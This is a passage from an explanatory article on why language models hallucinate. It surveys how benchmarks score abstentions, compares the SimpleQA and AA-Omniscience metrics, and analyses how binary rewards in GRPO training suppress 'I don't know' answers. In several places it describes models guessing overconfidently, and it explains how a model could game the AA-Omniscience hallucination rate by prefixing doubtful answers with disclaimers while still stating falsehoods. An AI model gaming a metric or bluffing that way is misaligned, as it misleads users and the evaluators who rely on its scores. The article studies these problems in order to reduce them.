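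Observation 1 helps explain how a model can rank higher on accuracy than another while making far more errors, as OpenAI's o4-mini did against GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The observation concerns scores, so it can't establish that any model guesses.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks used in four popular leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the leaderboards of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Removing duplicates left ten benchmarks, which the table groups by scoring method.

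| Benchmarks | What earns a point | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | the right option in a multiple-choice question | none |
| BBH | the right option or an exact match | none |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | an answer equivalent to the reference | none |
| HLE | the right option or an equivalent answer | none |
| IFEval | text that follows the instructions | none |
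| SWE-bench | a software patch that passes the tests | none |
| WildBench | quality on a ten-point scale, judged by a language model | minimal |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 to responses that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair responses with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing an invented fact. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers. This makes the expected score from bluffing higher than the threshold formula implies.

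The survey is good evidence that binary grading was the norm, but it covers only ten benchmarks and dates from June 2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. Some of the benchmarks are also less relevant to hallucination than others. A typical IFEval task is to summarise a web page in more than 300 words without using a comma, and it is hard to see when a model should abstain from that. The argument is much stronger for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, where a model can lack the knowledge it needs and still pick an option.

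Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough if these benchmarks stayed the same. They compare hallucination to the habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers the score on nearly every benchmark in the table, so a model that does well on a hallucination test by abstaining scores worse elsewhere. They also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain adoption.

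The strength of this argument depends on how much weight developers give each test, because a company that cared enough about one hallucination score could accept lower scores on ten other tests. SimpleQA's history suggests that developers tend to favor accuracy. The test's designers wanted models to answer as many questions as possible while declining those they were unsure of, but the headline figure is often plain accuracy, as in Google's announcement of Gemini 3.

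### From benchmark scores to finished models

An evaluation doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can only affect the model's behaviour indirectly. Kalai and colleagues hold that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms and when they choose which model to release. If a technique reduces both hallucination and accuracy, a team that judges it by accuracy will reject it. Such choices favour models that guess, even though no single model has learned to guess from the benchmark.

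This is plausible, and published model reports show that companies care about these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. But these reports don't show that companies use the scores to make decisions. Direct evidence would be a record of a developer rejecting a technique or candidate model because it led to too many abstentions. The *Nature* version gives no such example.

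Some evidence also counts against a strong form of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, during years when binary benchmarks dominated. The pressure from benchmarks may be real, but developers can evidently resist it, so its strength needs to be measured.

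A binary reward in reinforcement learning would act much more directly, because the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. The reward is a binary grader, so Observation 1 applies to it unchanged.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, in language-model research as well as in examinations. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes in how evaluators use them. The question itself should state the penalty, and the penalties should go into the main benchmarks, including ones such as SWE-bench, instead of into specialised hallucination tests. In the preprint's wording, the instruction asks the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

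Stating the penalty matters because people won't agree on a single one. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 deducts one point for each error, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. If the penalty is hidden and a developer thinks 90% is appropriate, a model built to the developer's standard will score lower than one that guesses more. Once the question states the threshold, the same model can do well at 50% and at 90% by changing how often it abstains.

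For this to work, a model has to answer when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. The model reports no probability. An evaluator can check its calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without having to interpret phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

### Four models and a consistency check

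In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, such as which years a particular person served as vice president. With this technique, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

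They scored the four reasoning models with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added. In the table, the average score without the check is before each arrow, and the average score with it is after. L is the penalty for an error, so the columns with L = 0 show accuracy.

| Model | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
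|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the plain questions, the check lowered every model's accuracy but also removed many errors. With L = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. It fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 made about thirty fewer errors and gave seven fewer right answers. Most users would probably prefer that result, but GPT-5 would look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

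When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). The procedure was different at L = 0, because abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at L = 0 come from that choice and don't show that a technique based on abstaining can improve accuracy.

The table also shows the effect of the penalty separately from the effect of stating it. With L = 1, using the check already gives a higher score on the plain questions, where the model is not told about the penalty, so even a hidden penalty would make this technique attractive. Stating the rule has a separate benefit because models change their behaviour even without the check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the plain questions, and its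 accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that errors carried no penalty.

The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too little at L = 3 and L = 9, where all four scored below zero without the check. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the question had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. The models seem to have either overestimated how often they were right or given the threshold too little weight, and it isn't possible to tell which from these scores.

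The experiment is a limited model of what developers would do. It covers one set of questions and one technique, and it assumes that developers adopt whatever raises the score. The technique also requires two answers and a comparison, while a plain model needs only one answer, so some developers might reject it for the extra computation under any scoring rule.

A more basic objection is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and describe realism as an advantage of ordinary questions over open rubrics. Most users would encounter the error rates found on plain questions, and a model could learn to obey stated thresholds perfectly and still guess whenever a prompt doesn't mention one. A company that builds a product on a model can partly solve this by putting a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives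 before the user's question, which the preprint allows for. Without a stated threshold, the model has to judge from the question itself how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues suggest that ordinary questions with penalties suited to their context could test this, though they expect the harms to be difficult to assess.

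## Metrics that separate wrong answers from abstentions

Accuracy treats errors and abstentions alike, so a grader needs a third category to tell them apart. SimpleQA, the set of questions Kalai and colleagues used for their consistency check, has such a category, and evaluators have built several metrics on it. These metrics can disagree about which of two models is better, and some give good scores to models of little use.

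### How SimpleQA works

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted to test whether models "know what they know". They asked human trainers to write short factual questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of these questions, and the team used the results to estimate that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because of ambiguous questions or conflicting sources.

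The questions in SimpleQA are deliberately hard. Trainers checked each one against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use it only if at least one response was wrong. SimpleQA error rates are useful for comparing models, but they probably overstate how often a model is wrong on everyday questions.

A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if any part contradicts the reference, and not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and advice to look it up is not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed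 with the grader on two.

The "not attempted" grade covers some vague answers as well as abstentions. If a paper has 120,000 citations, "113k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted because the grader treats it as too vague to confirm or contradict the reference. A model can therefore avoid some incorrect grades by answering vaguely.

### From three counts to one score

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, n the number of questions not attempted and N the total. Accuracy is c/N. Wei and colleagues also report accuracy on attempted questions, c/(c + i), which they call "correct given attempted". Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

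F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

They also describe a score that subtracts a penalty L for each wrong answer, (c − L × i)/N. With L = 1, this is the net score that Anthropic uses. With L = 9, the score is positive only if more than 90% of attempted answers are right, which no model they tested achieved.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted the one-point penalty for wrong answers in a larger test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric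 is only partly open.

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. If the heating value of a fuel is 24.8 units, "25" is partially correct. The two main formulas are

index = 100 × (c − i)/N

hallucination rate = i/(N − c).

N − c is the number of questions without a fully correct answer, including errors, partial answers and abstentions. The index is the net score, as Artificial Analysis now calls it, on a scale from −100 to 100. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the company also removed questions that had become too easy.

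Artificial Analysis limits its case for penalizing wrong answers to factual knowledge. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt to code a new feature can be useful even if it might not work. This is a reasonable objection to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to put the same penalties in programming tests such as SWE-bench, because a programmer can run a faulty patch and see it fail, whereas someone given a false birthday can't check it that way.

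### The same two models under each metric

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA without telling them the scoring rule. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The table applies each formula to these figures and to two hypothetical models, one that always abstains and one that answers only the easiest 5% of questions and gets them all right.

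| Metric | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstains | Five easy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.6% | 16.0% | 0% | 5% |
| Accuracy on attempts | 21.1% | 43.5% | undefined | 100% |
| F-score | 20.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Net score, or AA-Omniscience index | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 | +5 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 96.7% | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

Of the metrics here, o4-mini does better than GPT-5-mini only on accuracy. Per hundred questions, it gives 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, or about twelve extra errors for each extra right answer. GPT-5-mini therefore scores higher even if the penalty for a wrong answer is small, as long as it is above about 0.08 of a point.

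o4-mini got more of the plain questions right than GPT-5-mini because it guessed more, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it knows more. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference.

When told to guess in the second run, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. If its other answers were as accurate as before, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. Its abstentions were therefore mostly well placed, but more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong, so it could have abstained much more.

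Published figures for the same models also vary between runs. In OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered. For o4-mini, the figures were 24%, 75% and 1%. The later run used the default settings of an outside service, which may explain some of the difference. The net scores, −4 and −51, barely change the comparison, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy differs by six points between the two runs, more than the gap between the models in either run.

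### Models that answer too little

A model that always abstains gets a net score of 0, which is higher than the score of either real model in the table, even though it is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. They considered the problem rare in practice because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

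Some small models have since come much closer to always abstaining. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its index at −1, "earned by abstaining rather than hallucinating". GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had answered 39% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. The slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its index was −12, lower than the 0 it would have scored by never answering.

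This ranking is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and users can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-point penalty is a choice, though, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use half a point. On the SimpleQA figures, GPT-5-mini would then score +5.6 and o4-mini −17.8, so GPT-5-mini would do better than a model that never answers and o4-mini would still do worse.

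Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of its overall model ranking on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% on one minus the hallucination rate. A model that always abstained would thus earn a third of that combined 15%. With the SimpleQA figures in the same formula, GPT-5-mini would earn slightly more than a third and o4-mini less than half as much.

Accuracy on attempted questions is the easiest metric to exploit by answering too few questions. A model that answers only five easy questions, all correctly, scores 100%, and even a sixth answer with a 90% chance of being right would lower its expected score. Any answer less likely to be right than the model's current average has the same effect, however useful the answer might be. The metric means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts.

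### Why the F-score still encourages guessing

Both hypothetical models have low F-scores, but the F-score has the opposite weakness. Wei and colleagues credit Kalai with pointing out that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is usually much lower, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a model has c right answers, the denominator 2c + 2i + n equals D, and one question remains. The model's best guess has probability p of being right. If it abstains, its F-score is 2c/(D + 1). If it guesses, its expected F-score is (2c + 2p)/(D + 2). Guessing is better when

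p > c/(D + 1),

which is exactly half the F-score the model would get by abstaining.

Guessing raises a model's F-score when its chance of being right is more than half that score. The threshold is 10% for a model with an F-score of 20%, and 40% for one with an F-score of 80%. This difference is hard to justify, because the harm done by giving a wrong birthday doesn't depend on how many other questions the model got right. GPT-5-mini's threshold is about 12%. When it was told to guess, about 9% of its extra guesses were right, and its F-score fell from 23.4% to 22.0%.

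### Answers with a hedge

The same hedged response can get different grades in the two tests. SimpleQA's grader ignores expressions of doubt. If a model names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that it isn't sure, the grader marks the answer correct if the names are right and incorrect if one is wrong.

The AA-Omniscience grader treats an explicit statement of ignorance as an abstention, even if suggestions follow. In one of its worked examples, a model is asked which philosopher first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the grade is "not attempted". SimpleQA's grader would probably mark the same response incorrect, as it does in its examples for answers that mix right and wrong candidates. A model that put such a disclaimer before every doubtful answer could therefore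 lower its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience while still giving users the same false answers.

Neither approach gives credit for saying how likely an answer is to be right. If correct, "probably Weghorst" and "certainly Weghorst" earn the same point, and a wrong answer loses the same amount whether the model stated it as a guess or a fact. Kalai and colleagues accept that three grades are a simplification and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

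### One name, several denominators

Researchers and companies use "hallucination rate" for fractions with different denominators. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions the model didn't get right. Dividing by attempted questions is also natural, since it gives the chance that the model is wrong when it answers. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, these three calculations give 21%, 25% and 57%.

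The choice can also change which model looks worse. Suppose models A and B each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong. Model A gets 80 right and abstains on 10, while model B gets 20 right and abstains on 70.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10% | 10% |
| attempted questions | 11% | 33% |
| questions not answered correctly | 50% | 12.5% |

Either model has a 10% chance of giving a false answer to a question from this test. When the models do answer, model A's answers are more likely to be correct. Model B is better at abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer, which is what Artificial Analysis's rate is meant to measure. But that rate can rise even when a model improves. If model A answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its rate would go from 10/20 (50%) to 10/19 (about 53%).

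These definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't both be shares of the same total. If the 88% applies to the other 46% of questions, the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly, which fits its index of 13.

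Long answers complicate these metrics further because a single response can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. OpenAI has published "average hallucination rates" of about 1% to 38% for tests of long-form writing. Comparing these with rates from short-answer tests makes little sense, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones.

### Why calibration error measures something else

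Some benchmarks report calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam reports it and describes it as indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show why it can't serve as a hallucination rate. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, even though it always hallucinates. If the model instead always answers correctly but still states 0% confidence, it never hallucinates but has the largest possible calibration error.

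Wei and colleagues asked several models the same questions 100 times each and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two roughly matched for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, so it was well calibrated by this measure. But in the ordinary SimpleQA test, it still got 48% of the questions wrong and abstained on only 9%.

Calibration can help reduce hallucination if a product or its users act on the model's confidence scores. A product could withhold every answer below 75% confidence, which would remove most of the answers that are likely to be wrong if the model is well calibrated. If the product instead shows those answers with their low scores, users who ignore the scores will still be misled.

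## How a right-or-wrong reward changes a model during training

The threshold formula gives the best decision for a test-taker who knows the scoring rule, but a model in training doesn't calculate expected scores. The training algorithm updates the model's parameters after each batch of rollouts, so whether a binary reward produces guessing depends on how those updates affect how often the model abstains.

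### Turning rewards into updates

The standard algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO converts the reward of each rollout in a question's group into an advantage,

A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the rollout's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they differ. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, from the first word of the reasoning to the final answer. A positive advantage makes each of those tokens more likely in its context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

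With a binary reward, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact values. If k out of G rollouts are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. Each right rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each of the others has −√(k/(G − k)).

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for one question. One is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. The five wrong answers and the two abstentions all get (0 − 0.125)/0.33, or about −0.38.

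A binary reward therefore scores errors no higher than abstentions. The pressure against abstaining appears only when the rollouts are divided into attempts and abstentions. The six attempts have a combined advantage of 2.65 − 5 × 0.38, or about +0.76, because one of them is right. The two abstentions have a combined advantage of −0.76. A ternary reward that gave each abstention half a point would lift the abstentions above this group's mean.

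The table repeats the calculation for other groups with six attempts and two abstentions.

| Right answers among six attempts | Each right answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention | Six attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.76 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.55 |
| 6 | +0.58 | – | −1.73 | +3.46 |

The push away from abstaining is strongest on questions the model always gets right when it tries, which is desirable because a model that can solve a problem shouldn't decline it. The push is weaker on harder questions, but it never reverses. An error penalty would reverse it once the chance of being right fell below the correctness threshold.

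### Attempting as a separate decision

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, describe this with two probabilities. Let a be the probability that the model attempts the question and q the probability that an attempt is right. An attempt then earns q on average and an abstention earns 0. If q stays fixed, the rate of change of a during training is

a(1 − a)q.

This is the same as saying that the log-odds of attempting, log(a/(1 − a)), rise at the rate q. A model that starts by attempting a question 75% of the time will, after ten units of training time, attempt it 99.8% of the time if q is 0.5, 89% if q is 0.1 and 77% if q is 0.01. If q is 0, it will still attempt it 75% of the time. (The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison means anything.)

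The factor a(1 − a) is small when the model already attempts nearly every time, because there are few abstentions to suppress. If all eight responses in a group are attempts, their advantages add up to zero, so the decision to attempt gets no net push. A binary reward can directly discourage abstention only if, during training, the model sometimes abstains on questions it sometimes solves.

Chen and Li's equations leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as some variants of the algorithm do. Dividing changes the size of the push but not its direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives more weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, where the standard deviation is small. A lucky guess therefore has a large effect when it is the only right answer in a group of G. Its advantage is √(G −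 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*.

The equations' predictions depend mostly on the assumption that right and wrong attempts come from one shared decision. Chen and Li also consider a model in which a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are separate outcomes, each with its own adjustable probability. By their formula for one common form of training, a binary reward then shrinks errors and abstentions in the same proportion. A model that started with 12.5% right, 62.5% wrong and 25% abstentions would have about 36% wrong and 14% abstentions by the time it reached 50% right. If right and wrong attempts instead came from one shared decision and q never improved, the same model would move towards 17% right and 83% wrong.

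Real training should fall somewhere between these cases, because it also makes attempts more accurate. In the version of Chen and Li's model where q can improve, let κ be the speed at which the model gets better at solving, relative to the speed at which it changes how often it attempts. Their equations for a binary reward imply that the share of wrong answers rises only while the attempt rate a is below 1/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, a model that attempts a question less than half the time will at first make more errors, while one that attempts it more often will make fewer. Training can therefore reduce abstentions without increasing errors, even on the questions used for training.

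In the two-probability model, a binary reward always raises both a and q to 1, so the trained model eventually attempts every question and answers it correctly. That may be realistic for a mathematics problem within the model's reach, but not for a question about a birthday it never learned, because practice at reasoning won't reveal the date. For such a question, a can keep rising while q stays the same.

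In Chen and Li's experiment, right and wrong answers both became more common. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem and cut its reasoning short when necessary to leave room for an answer. They then trained it for 50 updates on 400 mathematics problems with a binary reward. On new problems from the same collection, right answers rose from 28.6% to 41.4% and wrong answers from 10.6% to 18.9%. On Omni-MATH, a harder set they had not used for training, right answers rose by 6.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 11.6.

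These results fit the idea that a binary reward favours submitting an answer over submitting none. But they are weak evidence about "I don't know" responses, because the trained model never gave one in either test, and nearly all of its missing answers came from running out of tokens. Finishing in time is also a useful skill, unlike answering a question the model should decline.

### The objection that a model doesn't choose

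Some readers will object that a language model only produces one token after another and doesn't choose between guessing and abstaining, so an argument about what a rational test-taker would do doesn't apply to it.

Training can make a model guess more often without the model ever comparing the value of a guess with the value of an abstention. *DeepSeekMath* gives one general form for the gradient of several training methods, including GRPO, in which each sampled token's probability goes up or down by an amount that depends on the reward. Suppose that in the group of eight, all six attempts begin with "Let's" and both abstentions begin with "There". The six copies of "Let's" have a combined advantage of +0.76, so the update makes that word a more likely opening, even though five of the six attempts were wrong. "There" becomes less likely. The tokens that appear only in the wrong attempts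 also become less likely, but they come after the opening word. After many updates, the model opens with "Let's" more often.

Real rollouts rarely divide so neatly. A reasoning model may write two pages of algebra before stating that it can't determine the answer, and no two rollouts will have the same text up to that point. An update on one rollout then affects others only because the same parameters produce them all. How far the effect spreads depends on the network as well as the reward.

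The objection does have some force against the stronger claim that a trained model will behave as an ideal test-taker would. Training changes a model's tendencies, and only on the basis of responses the model produces. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded small models for saying "I don't know". This worked on multiple-choice medical questions but failed on open-ended ones, mainly because the starting model seldom gave that response, so the algorithm had little to reinforce. An ideal test-taker would have switched to abstaining as soon as that had the higher expected reward. By the same reasoning, a model that never guesses at birthdays during training won't learn to guess at them merely because a guess has some expected value.

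### Questions that no rollout gets right

On a question where q = 0, every rollout scores 0, whether it attempts an answer or abstains. Every reward therefore equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. *DAPO* (2025), the report on an open training system, explains that a group with identical rewards produces no gradient. That system discards such groups and samples other questions until the batch is full.

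Where developers keep these groups, the only remaining term is the KL penalty, an optional part of GRPO that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. If the reference model abstained on the question, this penalty would tend to preserve the abstention. But according to *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the penalty's effect on the decision to answer includes the same factor, a(1 − a), as the reward's effect. Both effects nearly vanish once a model answers almost every time, so the penalty does little to restore lost abstentions.

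Groups with identical rewards are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that if each rollout has a probability p of being right, all G rollouts get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. They estimate that this probability averages 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates. This includes easy problems that every rollout solves and hard ones that none solves.

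A stranger's birthday nearly fits this case, but if a model picks dates at random, a group of eight guesses will include the right one about 2% of the time. The other 98% of groups don't change the model. In a group with a correct guess, that guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes any abstentions less likely. A model could therefore learn directly to guess birthdays, but only slowly, and only if a developer included such questions in training.

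*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes it as a defect that a fixed group size leaves hard questions without a learning signal, and proposes drawing more rollouts for them. This makes sense for mathematics, where a rare success may contain a good method. But it would also make lucky guesses more common in training, and so extend the pressure against abstaining to questions that would give no learning signal with a smaller group.

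A guess cannot earn a reward on a question with no right answer, such as a word problem with a missing number. Developers would also have little reason to include such questions in training, because the checker needs a reference answer. If a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards abstains less on these questions, the change must have come from training on other questions.

### From solvable questions to impossible ones

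Whether the change carries over to other questions depends on how much the model's decisions to answer them share. Che and colleagues show this in theory for rewards that penalize errors. If the model had a separate adjustable parameter for each question, training would move each decision towards the correct side of the threshold without affecting the others. If all questions share a limited internal signal, training on some of them can change the decisions on the rest. In their tests with real language models, training pushed the models towards abstaining, and within ten updates they stopped answering questions that they could still solve. This shows that abstaining can spread to questions where it is wrong, but the concern here is whether answering spreads in the same way. Che and colleagues also note that their theorem does not cover an ordinary Transformer, the kind of network behind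 current language models.

The grade-school mathematics experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov supports the same conclusion. When the error penalty was below the threshold above which abstaining would earn more reward on average, their model kept answering most of the problems on which its chance of success before training had been too low to justify an answer. When the penalty was four times the threshold, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved. Training seems to have shifted the choice to answer or abstain largely across all problems together. The question still had some effect, since at a penalty 25% above the threshold, the model abstained on 11% of the harder new problems and 1% of the others.

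The most direct evidence comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), in which Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open models on competition problems that all had answers, then tested them on questions that had none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell on unanswerable factual questions very different from the training problems, such as where all aliens are located.

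Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Although all the training problems were still mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B then declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training. They interpret this as the model learning to reason about uncertainty. The model could also have become more willing to decline anything that isn't a normal mathematics problem. Their tests don't rule this out, because all the answerable questions were in mathematics.

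Two details of the experiment limit how well its results apply to ordinary training. Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, so the group calculations above apply only loosely. They also instructed the model in every question to put "I don't know" in the box if it didn't know the answer. This probably made the model abstain more often during training than a model normally would on mathematics problems, so there were more abstentions for the reward to suppress. Developers who leave out the instruction might see a smaller effect.

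Training with a binary reward can make a model more overconfident on tasks it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.40 to 0.46. These results don't show whether the model also abstained less, which is a separate fault.

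Abstention also does not always generalize well. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning of search agents, which are models that look up information before answering, had opposite results depending on the starting model. A model that began reinforcement learning without preparatory training declined as many as 52% of questions, while one that had preparatory training was largely unaffected and kept answering. What a model learns about declining evidently depends on its earlier training as well as on the reward.

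Even where training does make a model abstain less often on impossible questions, the reason is still an inference. The update may have suppressed abstentions on solvable problems and this carried over, as the analysis of attempts suggests. But the drop could also happen without the model ever abstaining in training. Right answers to difficult problems tend to come from rollouts that keep going, try another approach and make a reasonable assumption where the wording is unclear, and training reinforces these habits along with the answers. Shi and colleagues show a trained model doing something similar. They deleted the starting number from a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard, and the model assumed that there were eighteen numbers and answered 37.

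An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same solvable problems, one in the usual way and one with every abstaining rollout excluded from the updates. If the second copy still declined impossible questions as often as before training, suppressed abstentions would be the cause. If both copies stopped declining, the habits learned from successful reasoning would be the better explanation, and rewarding abstentions more on solvable problems might not be enough to make the model decline impossible questions again. None of these studies made that comparison.

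## Training-pipeline choices that leave abstention unrewarded

The reward function is a small part of the training pipeline. Before applying it, developers choose examples for the model to imitate and questions for it to practise on. Afterwards, they choose which version of the model to keep. Any of these steps can remove "I don't know" answers, usually as a side effect of solving another problem, such as unreliable checking or wasted computation. DeepSeek-AI has documented most of the steps for R1, and open training recipes from 2026 make many of the same choices.

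### Starting examples that end in an answer

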